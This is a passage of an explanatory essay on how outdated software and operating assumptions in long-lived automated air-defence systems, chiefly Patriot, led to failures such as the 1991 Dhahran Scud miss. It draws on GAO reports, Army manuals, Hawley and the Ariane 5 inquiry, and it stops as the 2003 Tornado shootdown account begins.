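# Outdated design assumptions in long-lived automated defence systems

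## What does an automated defence system assume about the world?

An automated defence system is a weapon or warning system whose software detects and classifies objects and, in some modes, engages them without a human decision at each step. Armed forces use such systems against aircraft, missiles and drones, partly because a fast missile can leave people too little time to do the calculations. The systems are expensive and take many years to develop, so they stay in service for decades. During that time, the enemy's weapons, the air traffic and the places where the systems operate all change.

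Engineers who write software for an automated defence system must make assumptions about how fast a target can fly, how many objects the computer must track at once, and how a friendly aircraft will identify itself. A design assumption is any condition that the designers took to be true in use, whether or not they wrote it down. The operating environment is the set of conditions in which the system is actually used, including the threats, the friendly and civilian traffic, the geography, the hours of continuous running, and the other systems on the network. A mismatch is a difference between the two that changes how the system performs.

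A radar with a burnt-out amplifier has a fault, but a system can also fire at the wrong object while working exactly as designed, if its assumptions do not match its surroundings. Real accidents often combine faulty equipment, inadequate training and bad orders, and telling the causes apart requires some knowledge of what the software does at each step.

### Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx

Patriot is the US Army's main ground-based defence against aircraft and missiles. The Army developed the concept in 1961, according to *Patriot*, a reference page from the Washington think tank CSIS, and fielded the system between 1983 and 1985 (accounts differ) to defend against aircraft. Eighteen countries now own it or have ordered it. In June 2025, American crews in Qatar fired a record number of its interceptors in a single event, according to Norsk Luftvern's *Patriot Missile Systems* (2025). *Exquisite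 Defense Fails in Practice*, a critical page from the American watchdog group POGO, lists "outpacing the threat through 2048" among the promises made for the system.

Aegis is a ship combat system that links radar, computers and missile launchers. The US Navy designed it to protect aircraft carriers on the open ocean from massed Soviet missile attacks, and first sent it to sea in 1983 on the cruiser *Ticonderoga*. It is still in service on American cruisers and destroyers and in several allied navies, and many of those ships can now also engage ballistic missiles.

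Phalanx is a radar-guided 20 mm gun mounted on ships as a last defence against anti-ship missiles. It entered service in 1980 and can search for, track and fire at targets without an operator's command. The US Navy and many allied navies still use it, and a land version shoots at rockets and mortar shells.

### One aircraft, from detection to launch

*Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), a U.S. Army field manual for Patriot crews, describes in unusual detail the steps this kind of software goes through before a launch. Patriot has changed a great deal since then, so the details describe the system as it was in 1987.

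Suppose a friendly fighter is flying home, somewhat off its planned route, with a failed transponder. The transponder is the aircraft's half of identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio question-and-answer system that friendly aircraft use to identify themselves.

The Patriot radar does not rotate while it searches, so the crew point it in the direction from which battalion staff expect the greatest threat. They also enter the lowest angle at which it will search, so that it does not search hillsides. If a fighter flies below that angle, the battery will not detect it.

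If the radar detects an object, the software calculates its course and speed and predicts where the next return should appear. Tracking radars commonly accept returns only from a region around that prediction, called the range gate, so an error in the prediction can make the radar lose a real object. The battery also passes the track to a battalion computer, which checks whether other batteries are tracking the same object. That computer can hold only a limited number of tracks, and when it is full it drops the ones its rules rank as least threatening.

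Classification determines whether a tracked object is an aircraft, a ballistic missile, or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's own emissions. The software compares the track with classification criteria, which are the speeds, altitudes, flight paths and signals that its designers associated with each type. The U.S. Army did not include classification in its nine-step sequence of 1987, when Patriot was still mainly an anti-aircraft weapon, but a chapter from a later Army manual, *Patriot Air Defense System*, lists it as a separate radar function. *Test and Evaluation Plan (TEP) for the Patriot Advanced Capability-3 (PAC-3) Configuration-2* (Ash, Coard and colleagues, 1996) describes a software change that would identify anti-radiation missiles partly by their flight profile.

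In 1987, Patriot identified aircraft as friendly or hostile by adding up points. Before operations began, the crew or the battalion entered safe corridors, restricted areas and a speed limit for friendly aircraft. An aircraft gained points for meeting the friendly criteria and lost them for breaking the rules or jamming the radar. Every few seconds the software compared the total with its thresholds and labelled the aircraft friend, assumed friend, unknown or hostile. A valid reply in Mode 4, the encrypted military form of IFF, made it a "true friend" whatever its score. In this example, the fighter cannot reply and is outside its corridor, so its score falls far enough for the software to label it hostile.

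The system's response depends on the weapons control status, which higher headquarters directs. Under "weapons free", the software may automatically engage both hostile and unknown aircraft. Under "weapons tight" it may automatically engage only hostile ones, and under "weapons hold" it engages nothing automatically. If nobody selects a status, the system defaults to "tight", which makes the fighter eligible for automatic engagement.

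The software then ranks eligible targets by the importance of whatever they could attack and by the time left to stop them:

time to last launch = time for the target to reach the defended place − flight time of the interceptor

If the fighter could reach an airbase in 60 seconds and the interceptor needs 35, the battery has 25 seconds to fire. The calculation assumes that the target will turn towards the airbase, which is also what a friendly pilot does when returning there.

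The software also predicts an intercept point once a second from the target's current speed and heading. In automatic mode, it launches if the odds of a hit are acceptable, after a final IFF challenge. A valid Mode 4 reply cancels the launch, but the software skips this check if the battery's own IFF equipment is not working. The fighter sends no reply, so the battery fires.

If the status had been set to "hold", the software would not have fired at the same aircraft on the same path. Under the peacetime point values, the fighter might not have scored as hostile, but the Army kept those values in a classified volume, so outsiders cannot calculate its score.

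### Who decides to fire

In semi-automatic mode Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Identification has a separate switch, which the Army preferred to leave on automatic too because it believed software identified targets faster and more consistently than people did. A crew in semi-automatic mode could therefore be deciding whether to fire based on the software's identification of the target.

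In automatic mode, the operator's job is supervisory control, also called on-the-loop control, which means monitoring an automated process and intervening when necessary. Hawley (2017), a US Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of air defence systems, doubts in *Patriot Wars* that Patriot ever gave its operators much scope for this. Hawley describes the automatic mode as mostly all-or-none, with few points at which an operator can influence the engagement logic as it runs.

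Accounts differ on which mode the Army wanted crews to use. Hawley recalls that when the system was first fielded, the guidance was not to use automatic mode. The 1987 manual names it as the preferred mode, "because of the anticipated intensity of future conflicts". Both may be right if the guidance changed in between, and for 1987 the manual is the better evidence because it was written at the time. Its reason is a forecast about the operating environment, that attackers would come in such numbers that people could not keep up. The Army has since narrowed its use of automatic mode. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, crews now engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, in which a human decides whether to fire, but typically leave ballistic and anti-radiation missiles to automatic mode.

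### Six kinds of assumption

The most obvious assumptions are about the threat's speed, height and signature (the echo and signals by which a sensor recognises it). Patriot's designers designed it for aircraft, and the Army had to change the software before the system could engage ballistic missiles. It deployed that upgrade in 1988. By 1992 the list of new requirements for Patriot included stealth technology, drones and cruise missiles.

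Other assumptions concern how many friendly and civilian aircraft will be present. One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where very little is friendly. Patriot works lower down, where traffic is much more ambiguous. It shot down two allied aircraft in Iraq in 2003. The batteries had deployed in expectation of heavy missile attack, but Brookings reports nine ballistic missile attacks in the first 30 days, compared with 41,000 aircraft sorties.

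Assumptions about running time are easier to overlook. Under the 1987 manual, crews were supposed to move their batteries frequently, and each move meant restarting the system. A battery that stays in place can run for days. One at Dhahran did so in 1991, then missed a Scud missile because of a timing error that had grown with every hour of operation.

Terrain and sea matter because they hide targets and produce false echoes. Patriot crews mapped the hills around each new site, but they could skip this if combat was imminent. In that case, the radar searched down to whatever angle they had first entered. Waves interfere with a ship's radar, making a low-flying missile harder to detect over rough water than over calm water.

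Designers also make assumptions about the systems at the other end of the data link. A battery operating alone runs the same software as a connected one but has much less information. For example, when an aircraft jams the radar, a single battery may be able to measure the aircraft's direction but not its distance. The battalion computer can calculate the distance by triangulation, for which the Army wanted at least three batteries tracking the same jammer.

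The last kind of assumption concerns the operators' skill and attention. Patriot's automatic mode had an "operator override time", adjustable from 0 to 30 seconds, during which a target stayed on the display before launch. This delay protects a friendly aircraft only if somebody is watching, understands why the target is on the list and is prepared to overrule the software. People often accept a machine's output despite evidence against it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

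### Where an assumption is held, and who can change it

Two assumptions about the same thing can differ greatly in how hard they are to correct. Correcting an outdated safe corridor only requires typing in new values, while correcting an outdated rule for scoring aircraft that leave the corridor may require a new software release. The times in the table are order-of-magnitude estimates.

| Where it is held | Example | Who can change it | Roughly how fast |
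|---|---|---|---|
| Code or hardware | The points that Patriot gives for each identification criterion | The manufacturer, under a military programme office | Weeks for a small patch, years for an upgrade |
| Stored data | A threat library, the data on known emitters and weapons against which a system compares what it senses | Specialist intelligence and reprogramming centres | Days to months |
| Operator settings | Safe corridors, weapons control status, engagement mode | The crew, the battalion or higher headquarters | Seconds to hours |
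| Doctrine and training | The preference for automatic mode | Service headquarters and schools | A day for an order, years for habits |

Patriot's history shows how slow the process in the first row can be. The Army set requirements for the third generation, PAC-3, in May 1992. Ash and colleagues list twelve packages of changes to meet them, three in software and nine in hardware, each needing its own acquisition decision. The Army grouped these into three configurations and planned to release the second in November 1996. According to CSIS, the second entered service in 1998 and the third reached initial operating capability in 2001. Even the "quick" programme that followed the 1991 Gulf War was still in operational testing in 1993.

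A threat library can change faster because the program around it stays the same. But somebody must first record and analyse the new signal, and a new entry can only describe a threat in terms that the existing code can compare.

Written doctrine is the easiest thing to rewrite. The Army replaced its June 1984 Patriot manual in February 1987, but crews' learned behaviour changes more slowly. Hawley wrote in 2017, fourteen years after the shootdowns in Iraq, that the Army had changed the content of Patriot training but had not substantially lengthened it.

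In 1987 a battalion could switch a restricted area on or off during a battle, and its batteries accepted the change automatically over the data link. Operators had far less control over the rules for interpreting those areas. The designers supplied three sets of identification points, for peacetime, heightened alert and war. A crew could switch between sets but could not change any of the values, even if no set matched its situation.

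## Why do old settings survive when conditions change?

Patriot's crews could not change its code, but the manufacturer and the programme office could. They might still leave an outdated assumption in place because they do not know it is there, or because they think correcting it would cost too much or cause new faults.

### Patriot's inheritance from Safeguard

Engineers seldom write all the software for a new weapon from scratch. They reuse parts of older programs, along with the assumptions built into them. Hawley gives the example of Patriot, whose semi-automatic mode was only slightly more automated than its immediate predecessor, Hawk. Patriot's automatic mode was so different that Hawley asked the contractor's engineer about its algorithms. The engineer traced them to Safeguard, the first operational American defence against intercontinental ballistic missiles.

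Safeguard needed human permission to begin an engagement, after which the computer mostly ran the battle. Hawley thinks this was reasonable for a system meant to fight the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. A simple rule shows why. Let p be the probability that a tracked object is hostile. To keep the expected cost as low as possible, a system should fire when:

p > cost of a wrongful shot ÷ (cost of a wrongful shot + cost of a missed attacker)

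For Safeguard, a missed attacker could mean a nuclear explosion, and a wrongful shot was unlikely to hit anything friendly. If missing an attacker is a thousand times worse than a wrongful shot, the system should fire at anything with more than about a 0.1% chance of being hostile. Patriot may have friendly fighters overhead, and a wrongful shot can kill their crews. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold rises to 50%. (These ratios are illustrations and do not come from either system.)

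The base rate, the share of all observed objects that are hostile, also differs between the two environments. Suppose that software recognises 99% of hostile objects and wrongly labels 1% of friendly ones as hostile. If 90 out of 100 objects at the edge of space are hostile, almost every "hostile" label there will be correct. If only 10 out of 1,000 objects near a busy airbase are hostile, the same software will label about ten attackers and ten friendly aircraft as hostile, so half of those labels will be wrong and relying on them would be dangerous.

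Hawley gives two reasons for including an automatic mode in Patriot. It was available from Safeguard, and it might have been useful in some Cold War situations, such as an attack by more missiles than people could handle. But he complains that nobody critically considered how Patriot's environment differed from Safeguard's. He worked on development studies for Patriot from the late 1970s until its fielding, and says this early work found the algorithms too "brittle" for use against conventional aircraft, meaning they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations.

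The only source for the Safeguard story appears to be Hawley's recollection of what one unnamed engineer told him, published more than thirty years after the Army fielded Patriot. The defence news site Breaking Defense repeats the story but cites Hawley, and it goes further than he does by describing the software as "biased towards shooting". The argument about the two environments would still apply if Patriot's engineers had written all the software themselves, but the cause would then be a poor design choice rather than reuse.

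### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

People who reuse or maintain a program can check its assumptions only if they can find them. In his lecture *Software Aging*, the Canadian software engineer Parnas (1994) blames deadlines for much of the difficulty in finding them. Programmers and managers neglect documentation because it does not speed up the next release. If a contract requires it, the company may hire a technical writer who does not understand the system, and the maintenance programmers then ignore the documentation because it is inaccurate.

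Even a careful team could not write down everything. Lehman explains in *Laws of Software Evolution Revisited* that a program is finite, while the world it operates in has potentially unlimited detail. Designers therefore have to leave things out, and in doing so they make assumptions about the world, many without noticing.

The loss of the European rocket Ariane 5 on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, is a civilian example that is much better documented than the Safeguard story. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the unit that measured the rocket's orientation and movement. Its software was practically the same as on Ariane 4. One function aligned the unit before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that Ariane 4's operators could quickly restart an interrupted countdown. Ariane 5 did not need this feature, but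 the project kept it "for commonality reasons".

Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times faster than Ariane 4. About 37 seconds into the flight sequence, software in the inertial reference unit was converting a number related to that speed into a 16-bit format, which can't hold values above 32,767. The number was too large, and the unit's computer shut down, as its specification required after any such error. The backup unit ran identical software and had already shut down for the same reason. The main computer then treated diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and turned the engine nozzles so far that the rocket broke up.

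The engineers had looked for this kind of error. They found seven variables that could cause it and protected four, leaving the other three unprotected because they believed that these were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. The Inquiry Board found no direct reference to this reasoning in the source code, and concluded that the volume of documentation had hidden the assumption from outside reviewers. The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against it.

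A rocket's engineers know its planned flight path and can simulate it on the ground, but the designers of an air defence system have to guess what an enemy will do decades later. Secrecy also limits who can check that guess. For instance, few outsiders could have noticed an outdated value among Patriot's classified peacetime identification points.

Leveson, in *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems*, argues that manufacturers must tell their customers what operating environment they assumed in their safety analysis. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board likewise wanted suppliers to declare the limits of every mission-critical device. Neither measure would reveal an assumption the designers had not noticed, but either would have helped with Ariane 5, where several partners had discussed the decision and agreed to it.

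### The cost of testing again

A military certifies a weapon on evidence that one particular version meets its specification. A change to the code weakens that evidence, because altering one routine can affect others that use the same data. The programme then has to repeat some of its tests, which for an air defence system can require aircraft, target missiles and a firing range. Hawley writes that there is rarely time or funding to "re-conceptualize, redesign, or retest a system".

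Hawley blames this partly on the order in which the US Department of Defense develops its systems. Officials define detailed requirements at the start, and the programme then moves through development, testing, deployment and use in the field. He calls this an "irreversible waterfall" because information flows in only one direction. Most serious evaluation takes place just before the formal reviews, when the design is nearly complete. If a tester discovers then that the requirements describe the wrong environment, the programme has few options. Its managers answer mainly for schedule and budget, so they often field the system without fixing the problem.

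The development sequence can also make a system's assumptions old before anyone uses it. An assumption kept from the Army's first concept for Patriot would have been about twenty years old when the first crews took over. The sequence is not irreversible over a weapon's whole life, since the Army has upgraded Patriot several times, but a major upgrade such as PAC-3 began with new requirements and took years.

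Corrections also tend to become more expensive as a program ages. Parnas observes that the easiest way to add a feature is to add new code, because the existing code is hard to understand. The program grows, and a change that once affected one or two places now affects many. If several versions are in use, programmers must make the change in each. One of Lehman's laws is that a program becomes more complex as people change it, unless they work to reduce the complexity. That work uses staff and money that could have gone into adapting the program. A programme office can therefore save money this year by postponing a correction, but the correction will be harder later.

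### Trust after apparent success

In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews used automatic mode against Iraq's Scud missiles because people had too little time to direct each engagement. The Army considered the results a triumph, although outside analysts soon disputed how many Scuds Patriot had stopped. Hawley writes that self-congratulation led to complacency, and then to unwarranted trust in automatic mode. There were anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, which he attributes to errors in classification and identification. The Army nevertheless reduced its crews' experience level and training after the war.

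Hawley says he warned system and training developers in 1992 and "got nowhere". He has a stake in that dispute, and he wrote this account after Patriot shot down two allied aircraft in Iraq in 2003. However, he did write a paper on the subject in 1992, and he recalls that a senior member of the Army's investigating team later told him the paper had predicted what happened.

A system that has worked well deserves more trust, but only in the conditions in which it worked. As a statistical rule of thumb, if a system has operated n times without a particular failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, or 1% after 300 uses. The rule assumes that future uses will resemble past ones, so even 300 successful shots at Scuds would be little evidence of how the software would label a friendly fighter with a broken transponder. Ariane 4's record was misleading in the same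 way, because that rocket could not gain horizontal speed fast enough to trigger the error.

### How unchanged software becomes wrong

Parnas argues that software ages. He accepts that a program is a mathematical product, so one that is correct today will still be correct in a hundred years, but he considers this irrelevant because owners need different things from a program as time passes. A program ages if it is not updated, which he calls "lack of movement". Updates can also age it if the programmers do not understand the original design. He calls this "ignorant surgery", and warns that after enough of it nobody understands the program, including its original designers.

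In "Software Aging", David Parnas uses "lack of movement" to mean the failure to update software as needs change. His example is fairly harmless. The first software product he built, in 1960, would still do its job perfectly if he could find the right computer, but nobody would want to use it. An air defence system can become outdated in a worse way, because its job changes when an enemy buys a new missile or airliners start using a new route.

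Lehman's laws concern programs that operate in the real world. The first is that people must continually adapt such a program or it will become progressively less satisfactory. As the world changes, more of the program's assumptions become false, and nobody can predict what will happen when the program depends on a false one. A system can therefore work well for years and then suddenly misbehave. Lehman adds that installing a program also changes the conditions around it. This effect may be especially strong in air defence, because an enemy who learns how a system works has good reason to attack in a way its designers did not expect.

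Lehman has little evidence for what he calls laws. He studied about five systems, including an IBM operating system, and had at best some twenty data points. He admits that the data did not yet provide statistically significant support and that "strong intuition" influenced his choice of the word "laws". His reasoning makes it plausible that a weapon's assumptions will go out of date, but an army cannot use it to predict how quickly that will happen.

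Leveson studies the relations between the parts of a system, and uses the term asynchronous evolution for cases in which one part changes and the others do not change to match. In one of her examples, Ariane 5, the trajectory changed but the software did not. She also treats the people who operate a system as part of it. A supervisor needs an accurate understanding of both the airspace and the automation, and either understanding can become outdated.

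Patriot after 1991 fits this description, although Leveson does not discuss it. The Army relied more on automatic mode while giving its crews less training to supervise it. An inspector who examined only the software would have found nothing new. Leveson's idea is useful here because it covers everything that depended on the old arrangement, including training courses and written procedures.

### The case for leaving settings alone

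There are good arguments against updating military software as often as possible, even if its old assumptions are dangerous. Parnas reports that even in the early years of the industry, observers documented systems in which each correction introduced, on average, more than one new error. If the average were 1.2, 100 corrections would leave the program with 20 more errors. Sometimes the owners could only abandon the product or stop repairing it. A correction can also be incomplete, as when Patriot's programmers improved a timing calculation in some parts of the code but not others before the failure at Dhahran.

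Operators also learn how a system behaves, and a change can make that knowledge wrong. Another of Lehman's laws, on familiarity, is that the more changes a release contains, the harder it is for everyone involved to understand it. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from a Georgetown University research centre, recommends that developers keep a consistent design philosophy in systems they expect to upgrade, and explain any departure from it to existing users. Leveson gives the example of the solar observatory SOHO. Controllers lost contact with it in 1998, partly because nobody had told the operators about a functional change in a software procedure.

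The remaining argument for keeping old settings is that they have passed their tests and a replacement has not. This argument is strong only while the system operates in the conditions the tests covered, because outside them the old results no longer show that the settings are safe. The Inquiry Board presumed that the Ariane project had kept the alignment function because it seemed unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4. That reasoning was sensible for further Ariane 4 flights, but for Ariane 5 it was a guess, and a simulation on the ground could have shown that it was wrong.

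The Board favoured the opposite presumption, that software is faulty until the best available methods show it to be correct. An army could not apply this literally to a system in the field, because switching off an air defence battery to check its code may leave people unprotected. A more practical version would apply when the system moves to a new region, faces a new threat or connects to a new network. Whoever orders the move would then have to show that the old tests still cover the new conditions.

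There is also much less reason to leave operator settings, such as safe corridors, unchanged. Changing them cannot introduce a programming error, although somebody can still enter the wrong coordinates.

An organisation can also leave the code alone and restrict its use. The Inquiry Board's first recommendation was to switch off the alignment function immediately after lift-off. The Army's early guidance against using Patriot's automatic mode, if Hawley remembers it correctly, was a similar measure. Such a restriction is quick and avoids rewriting the engagement logic, but it lasts only as long as people remember the reason for it. The Army's guidance lasted about three years at most, from the fielding of Patriot to the 1987 manual.

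## Why did a Patriot battery miss the Scud at Dhahran in 1991?

On 25 February 1991, near the end of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks near the air base at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. It killed 28 American soldiers and wounded 98. A Patriot battery was protecting the air base, but it never fired, probably because its computer was looking for the missile in the wrong part of the sky.

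*Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US General Accounting Office (GAO), is the main public source on the failure. GAO, which audits government programmes for Congress, interviewed the officials responsible for the software and examined parts of the code. Readers can check most of the report's arithmetic with a calculator.

### What the designers expected

The Army designed Patriot to fight in Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2, or 1,500 mph. It expected a battery to operate for only a few hours at one site and then move to avoid detection.

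In Saudi Arabia, the Army put its Patriot batteries in fixed positions to defend airfields, ports and cities. The Scuds flew at about Mach 5, or 3,750 mph. When the Scud arrived on 25 February, Alpha Battery, which protected the air base, had been running for over 100 hours without a restart.

The Army knew that the Al-Hussein, the version of the Scud that Iraq used, was faster than the Soviet missiles it had prepared Patriot for in the 1980s. Davis (1992), a GAO official, told Congress in *Operation Desert Storm* that the Army and its main contractor changed the software to deal with the higher speed in less than a week in August 1990. They do not seem to have reviewed the assumption about running time in the same way, and it may not even have been in writing. Ladkin (2015) points out in *Causal Analysis of the 1991 Patriot Missile System Failure* that GAO never says whether Patriot's requirements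 contained a limit on running time.

### How the clock error grew

The Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second from when the system started. It multiplied this count by 0.1 to get the time in seconds.

Computers store fractions as sums of halves, quarters, eighths and so on. In that form 0.1 never ends, just as 1/3 never ends in decimals (0.333...). Patriot's computer, a 1970s design, had registers only 24 bits long, so it cut the number off and stored about 0.0999999046. Each count therefore came out too short by about 0.000000095 seconds. After 100 hours the clock had counted 3,600,000 tenths of a second:

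3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 seconds ≈ 0.3433 seconds

A third of a second matters because the software used the time of the last detection, together with the object's speed, to position the range gate. If it found the object inside the gate, it confirmed the object as a Scud and kept tracking it. An error in the time moved the whole gate:

shift of the range gate = error in time × speed of the target

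GAO's table gives the shift for a Scud. The last column shows the shift for an aircraft flying at Mach 2, about 670 metres per second, calculated with the same formula.

| Hours since restart | Error in time (seconds) | Shift for a Scud, from GAO (metres) | Shift for a Mach 2 aircraft, calculated (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 18 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 46 |
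| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 111 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 | 166 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 230 |

Project officials told GAO that Patriot would not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50%, which happened after about 20 hours. By the time of the attack, Alpha Battery's shift was about five times that limit.

GAO's figures are slightly inconsistent. A shift of 687 metres in 0.3433 seconds implies a target speed of about 2,000 metres per second, but at GAO's stated speed of 3,750 mph (1,676 metres per second), the shift would be only about 575 metres. GAO probably calculated the table for the Al-Hussein and quoted a rounder figure for Scuds in the text. Davis's testimony gives the Al-Hussein's speed as 6,500 to 7,200 feet per second (roughly 1,980 to 2,195 metres per second), which fits the table. Either shift is far beyond the limit, so the discrepancy does not affect the conclusion.

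The error was harmless in the conditions the designers expected. After four hours of running, it was about 0.014 seconds, in which a Mach 2 aircraft flies about 9 metres. At Dhahran, the running time was 25 times as long and the target about three times as fast, so most of the increase came from the running time, the assumption the Army had not revised. A Scud arriving four hours after a restart would have been about 27 metres from the centre of the gate, well within the limit.

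### Why the error did not cancel out

GAO's explanation has a gap. To predict where a missile will be, the software needs the time between two radar pulses, so how long the system has been running shouldn't matter. If both pulse times are too small by one part in a million, the difference between them is also too small by one part in a million. For pulses a second apart, that would put a Scud's predicted position off by about two millimetres.

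Skeel's *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, in the mathematics newspaper *SIAM News* (July 1992), raises this objection and offers an answer. When the Army took Patriot to the Gulf, programmers modified its roughly 20-year-old assembly code several times to cope with fast ballistic missiles. At least one modification added a subroutine that converted clock time more accurately. The program needed this subroutine in about half a dozen places, but the programmers did not insert it in all of them.

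The software then subtracted an old, inaccurate time for one pulse from a new, accurate time for another, so the errors no longer cancelled. After 100 hours the calculated interval was too long by the full 0.3433 seconds, and the computer predicted a position for the Scud more than half a kilometre too far along its path.

Skeel's mathematical objection is convincing, and anyone can check it. The story about the subroutine is harder to assess, because Skeel attributes it only to "further inquiries" without naming a source. GAO examined the assembly code and does not mention a half-finished change. But GAO also doesn't explain why the time since start-up affected the prediction, a question Ladkin was still discussing with other safety engineers in 2015. Skeel's account would explain this, and it also fits GAO's table, in which the shift grows steadily with running time.

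If Skeel is right, the original anti-aircraft software was even safer than the 9-metre figure suggests, and an attempt to make the clock more accurate introduced the fault. That would make the failure at Dhahran partly a programming mistake. The outdated assumption still mattered because the mistake did little harm in the first few hours after each restart, and a battery that moved as often as the designers expected would probably never have run long enough to lose track of a Scud.

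### The Israeli recordings

Patriot had no built-in data recorder. Portable recorders were available, but US commanders chose not to use them for fear that plugging one in could shut the system down unexpectedly. A malfunction had appeared right after somebody connected a recorder, according to *Deadly Round-Off Error* (Saǧlam, 2016), a student paper that draws on the work of the MIT professor Theodore Postol. There were also only 14 recorders for 26 batteries in Saudi Arabia and Israel.

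It was reasonable for the commander of a single battery not to attach a data recorder. If the recorder caused a shutdown during an attack, people could die, and a recording would not help the crew that night. However, every Patriot battery ran similar software, so a recording from one could have revealed a fault in all of them. Israeli commanders did use recorders on the batteries they controlled, and passed the data to the US Army. An automatic check on the position of the range gate might also have caught the drift, without extra equipment.

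On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Patriot Project Office in Huntsville, Alabama, received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours of continuous running. Officials there confirmed that the system was losing accuracy, but assumed that other crews, unlike the Israelis, did not run their systems for eight hours or more at a time.

That belief had some basis. The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), based on Army documents that the Associated Press had obtained, says that crews usually shut their computers off briefly after several hours. But the office had just received evidence that at least one battery had run longer, and GAO does not report that anyone asked the other crews.

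The officials also did not use the data to work out when the system would fail. The shift grows in proportion to time, so a 20% shift after eight hours meant a 50% shift, and failure, after 20 hours. Knowing this, they could have told every crew to restart the system at least twice a day.

### Two weeks to deliver a correction

The Project Office released corrected software on 16 February, only five days after it received the Israeli data. The software then took another ten days to reach Dhahran.

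On 21 February the office sent Patriot users a message warning that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, and said a software change was coming. The message did not define "very long", so crews could not tell from it whether 10, 20 or 100 hours was dangerous. Army officials later told GAO that they had presumed nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target, so they saw no need for more detailed guidance.

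The Seattle Times says that the technicians sent no alert because they considered the problem minor. GAO's version is probably more accurate, since it comes from a later investigation and gives the date and content of the message. Both accounts say that the office did not treat the problem as urgent. An Army report quoted in the newspaper gave the reason that "no prior related tracking problems had been seen". This was weak evidence, because few American batteries were recording data that could have shown such problems.

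The corrected software reached Saudi Arabia on 24 February, the day before the attack, but did not reach Dhahran until 26 February. According to Saǧlam, the cassettes carrying it had landed in Riyadh without the highest delivery priority. The Army told GAO that it needed time to arrange air and ground transport in a war zone.

The crews did not need to wait for it, because restarting a Patriot system took only 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. Restarting every eight hours would have put a battery out of action for less than five minutes a day and kept the shift for a Scud below about 55 metres. Neighbouring batteries could have taken turns so that only one was off at a time. By comparison, the Army installed new versions of the software six times during the conflict, and each installation required a shutdown of at least one to two hours.

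The message of 21 February did not say how many hours a battery could run before it needed a restart. This omission mattered so much because the office could have sent an instruction to restart the same way it sent the warning, without delivering any cassettes.

### What the crew could see

Once the range gate was in the wrong place, the operators had very little chance of correcting the error. Saǧlam reports that they were expecting the missile, because a unit further forward had tracked it heading for Dhahran. But Alpha Battery's computer did not find the object in the range gate, so it treated the first detection as false and displayed no target. The battery therefore had no target to engage, whether the crew had to authorise the engagement (semi-automatic mode) or the software could start it alone (automatic mode).

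Major Larry Hollars, who commanded the battalion, was watching on a monitor in an underground bunker. The Seattle Times reports that he saw the Scud come within about 20 miles of the air base and realised that Alpha's radar was not tracking it. At 2,000 metres per second, a missile covers that distance in about 16 seconds, so Hollars would not have had time to order a restart even if he had known about the clock.

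### How certain the explanation is

Army investigators considered the software problem the most likely cause of the failure, but they said the exact reason would never be known for sure. Nobody recorded data from Alpha Battery, so the 687-metre shift is a calculation.

An earlier explanation blamed the missile's speed. Orr, summarizing a June 1991 *Aviation Week* article online, cites a retired officer from the Patriot project who thought this Scud was flying faster than normal. On this account, its speed exceeded limits that the programmers had set in the tracking calculation, so the system did not display it as a target. That would also be a mismatch between the design and the threat, and the crew would have seen the same thing on their screens.

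The evidence that clock drift caused the miss is much stronger. The Israelis measured the drift on a working battery, GAO found its cause in the code, and the calculated shift in the range gate after 100 hours is far beyond the limit. An unusually fast Scud could have made the shift larger, but the battery would probably have lost track of a slower one too.

The correction appears to have worked. GAO repeated the key calculations for longer running times, and the Army ran an endurance test to check whether long use caused other faults.

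It is less clear whether a working clock would have saved the soldiers, because Patriot still had to destroy the Scud after tracking it. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), a later report on Patriot's performance, found strong evidence that Patriot had destroyed its target in only about 9% of cases, and weaker evidence in another 16%. The true success rate may have been higher, but the Army had collected too little data to tell.

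## Why did Patriot shoot down friendly aircraft in 2003?

Twelve years after a Patriot battery at Dhahran failed to fire at a missile, Patriot batteries fired at friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. They shot down a British Tornado on 22 March 2003 (23 March in Kuwait) and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three people. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot attacked a Patriot battery that he mistook for an enemy one.

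Patriot's job in this war was to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles. It could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, but it had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that independently advises the US Secretary of Defense. Under those rules, a crew would have had no reason to fire at anything they knew to be an aircraft. Both shootdowns began when Patriot's software labelled an aircraft, or a false echo near one, as a missile.

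### A Tornado on its way home

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) is the fullest public account of the first shootdown. It summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force's Board of Inquiry, which examined the wreckage and the aircraft's data recorder and read witness statements from British and American personnel.

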